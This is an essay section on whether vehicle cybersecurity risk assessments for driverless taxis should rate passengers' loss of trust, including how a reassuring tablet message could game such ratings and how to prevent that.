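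### Should loss of trust count as harm?

Alam and colleagues, whose simulated attacks reduced passengers' trust in a taxi, propose that engineers assess human impacts in addition to the standard's four impact categories. An engineer who considered only injuries, costs, disruption and leaked data might rate an unexplained detour as minor. The standard already allows teams to add categories if they document the additions, so a company could adopt the proposal without waiting for a new edition.

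There is a good case for rating the human impact of attacks. If an attack frightens people away from driverless taxis that are safer than human drivers, some of them may be injured in ordinary cars instead, and an assessment of the taxi won't count those injuries. Such a rating would give engineers a reason to prevent attacks that disturb passengers without endangering them.

However, a company can reduce the loss of trust without making the attack any harder. Suppose a team rates the operational impact of the unexplained detour as moderate and its feasibility as high, giving a risk of 3. It then adds a "major" loss of trust, which raises the risk to 4. The company could bring the risk back to 3 by securing the route data, which would lower the feasibility to medium. But it could also program the tablet to describe every detour as "a faster route". If that halved passengers' alarm and reduced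 the impact from major to moderate, the risk would also fall to 3. Both measures would lower the rating by the same amount, but the message would cost much less.

The reassuring message would also leave passengers worse informed. After a real attack, some loss of trust is warranted, and a suspicious passenger may call for help in time. A silent attack would get a low rating for human impact because nobody noticed it, even though it gives passengers no chance to respond.

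A company could avoid this by rating the loss of trust as if passengers knew about the attack, and by lowering the rating only for changes that make the attack harder or limit its effects. It would also need a way to convert questionnaire scores into ratings, since it isn't obvious whether a given fall on a five-point scale should count as moderate or major. Some consequences of lost trust don't need a new category. If a startled driver might seize the wheel and crash, as one did in the Coventry simulator, engineers can already count the crash under safety.
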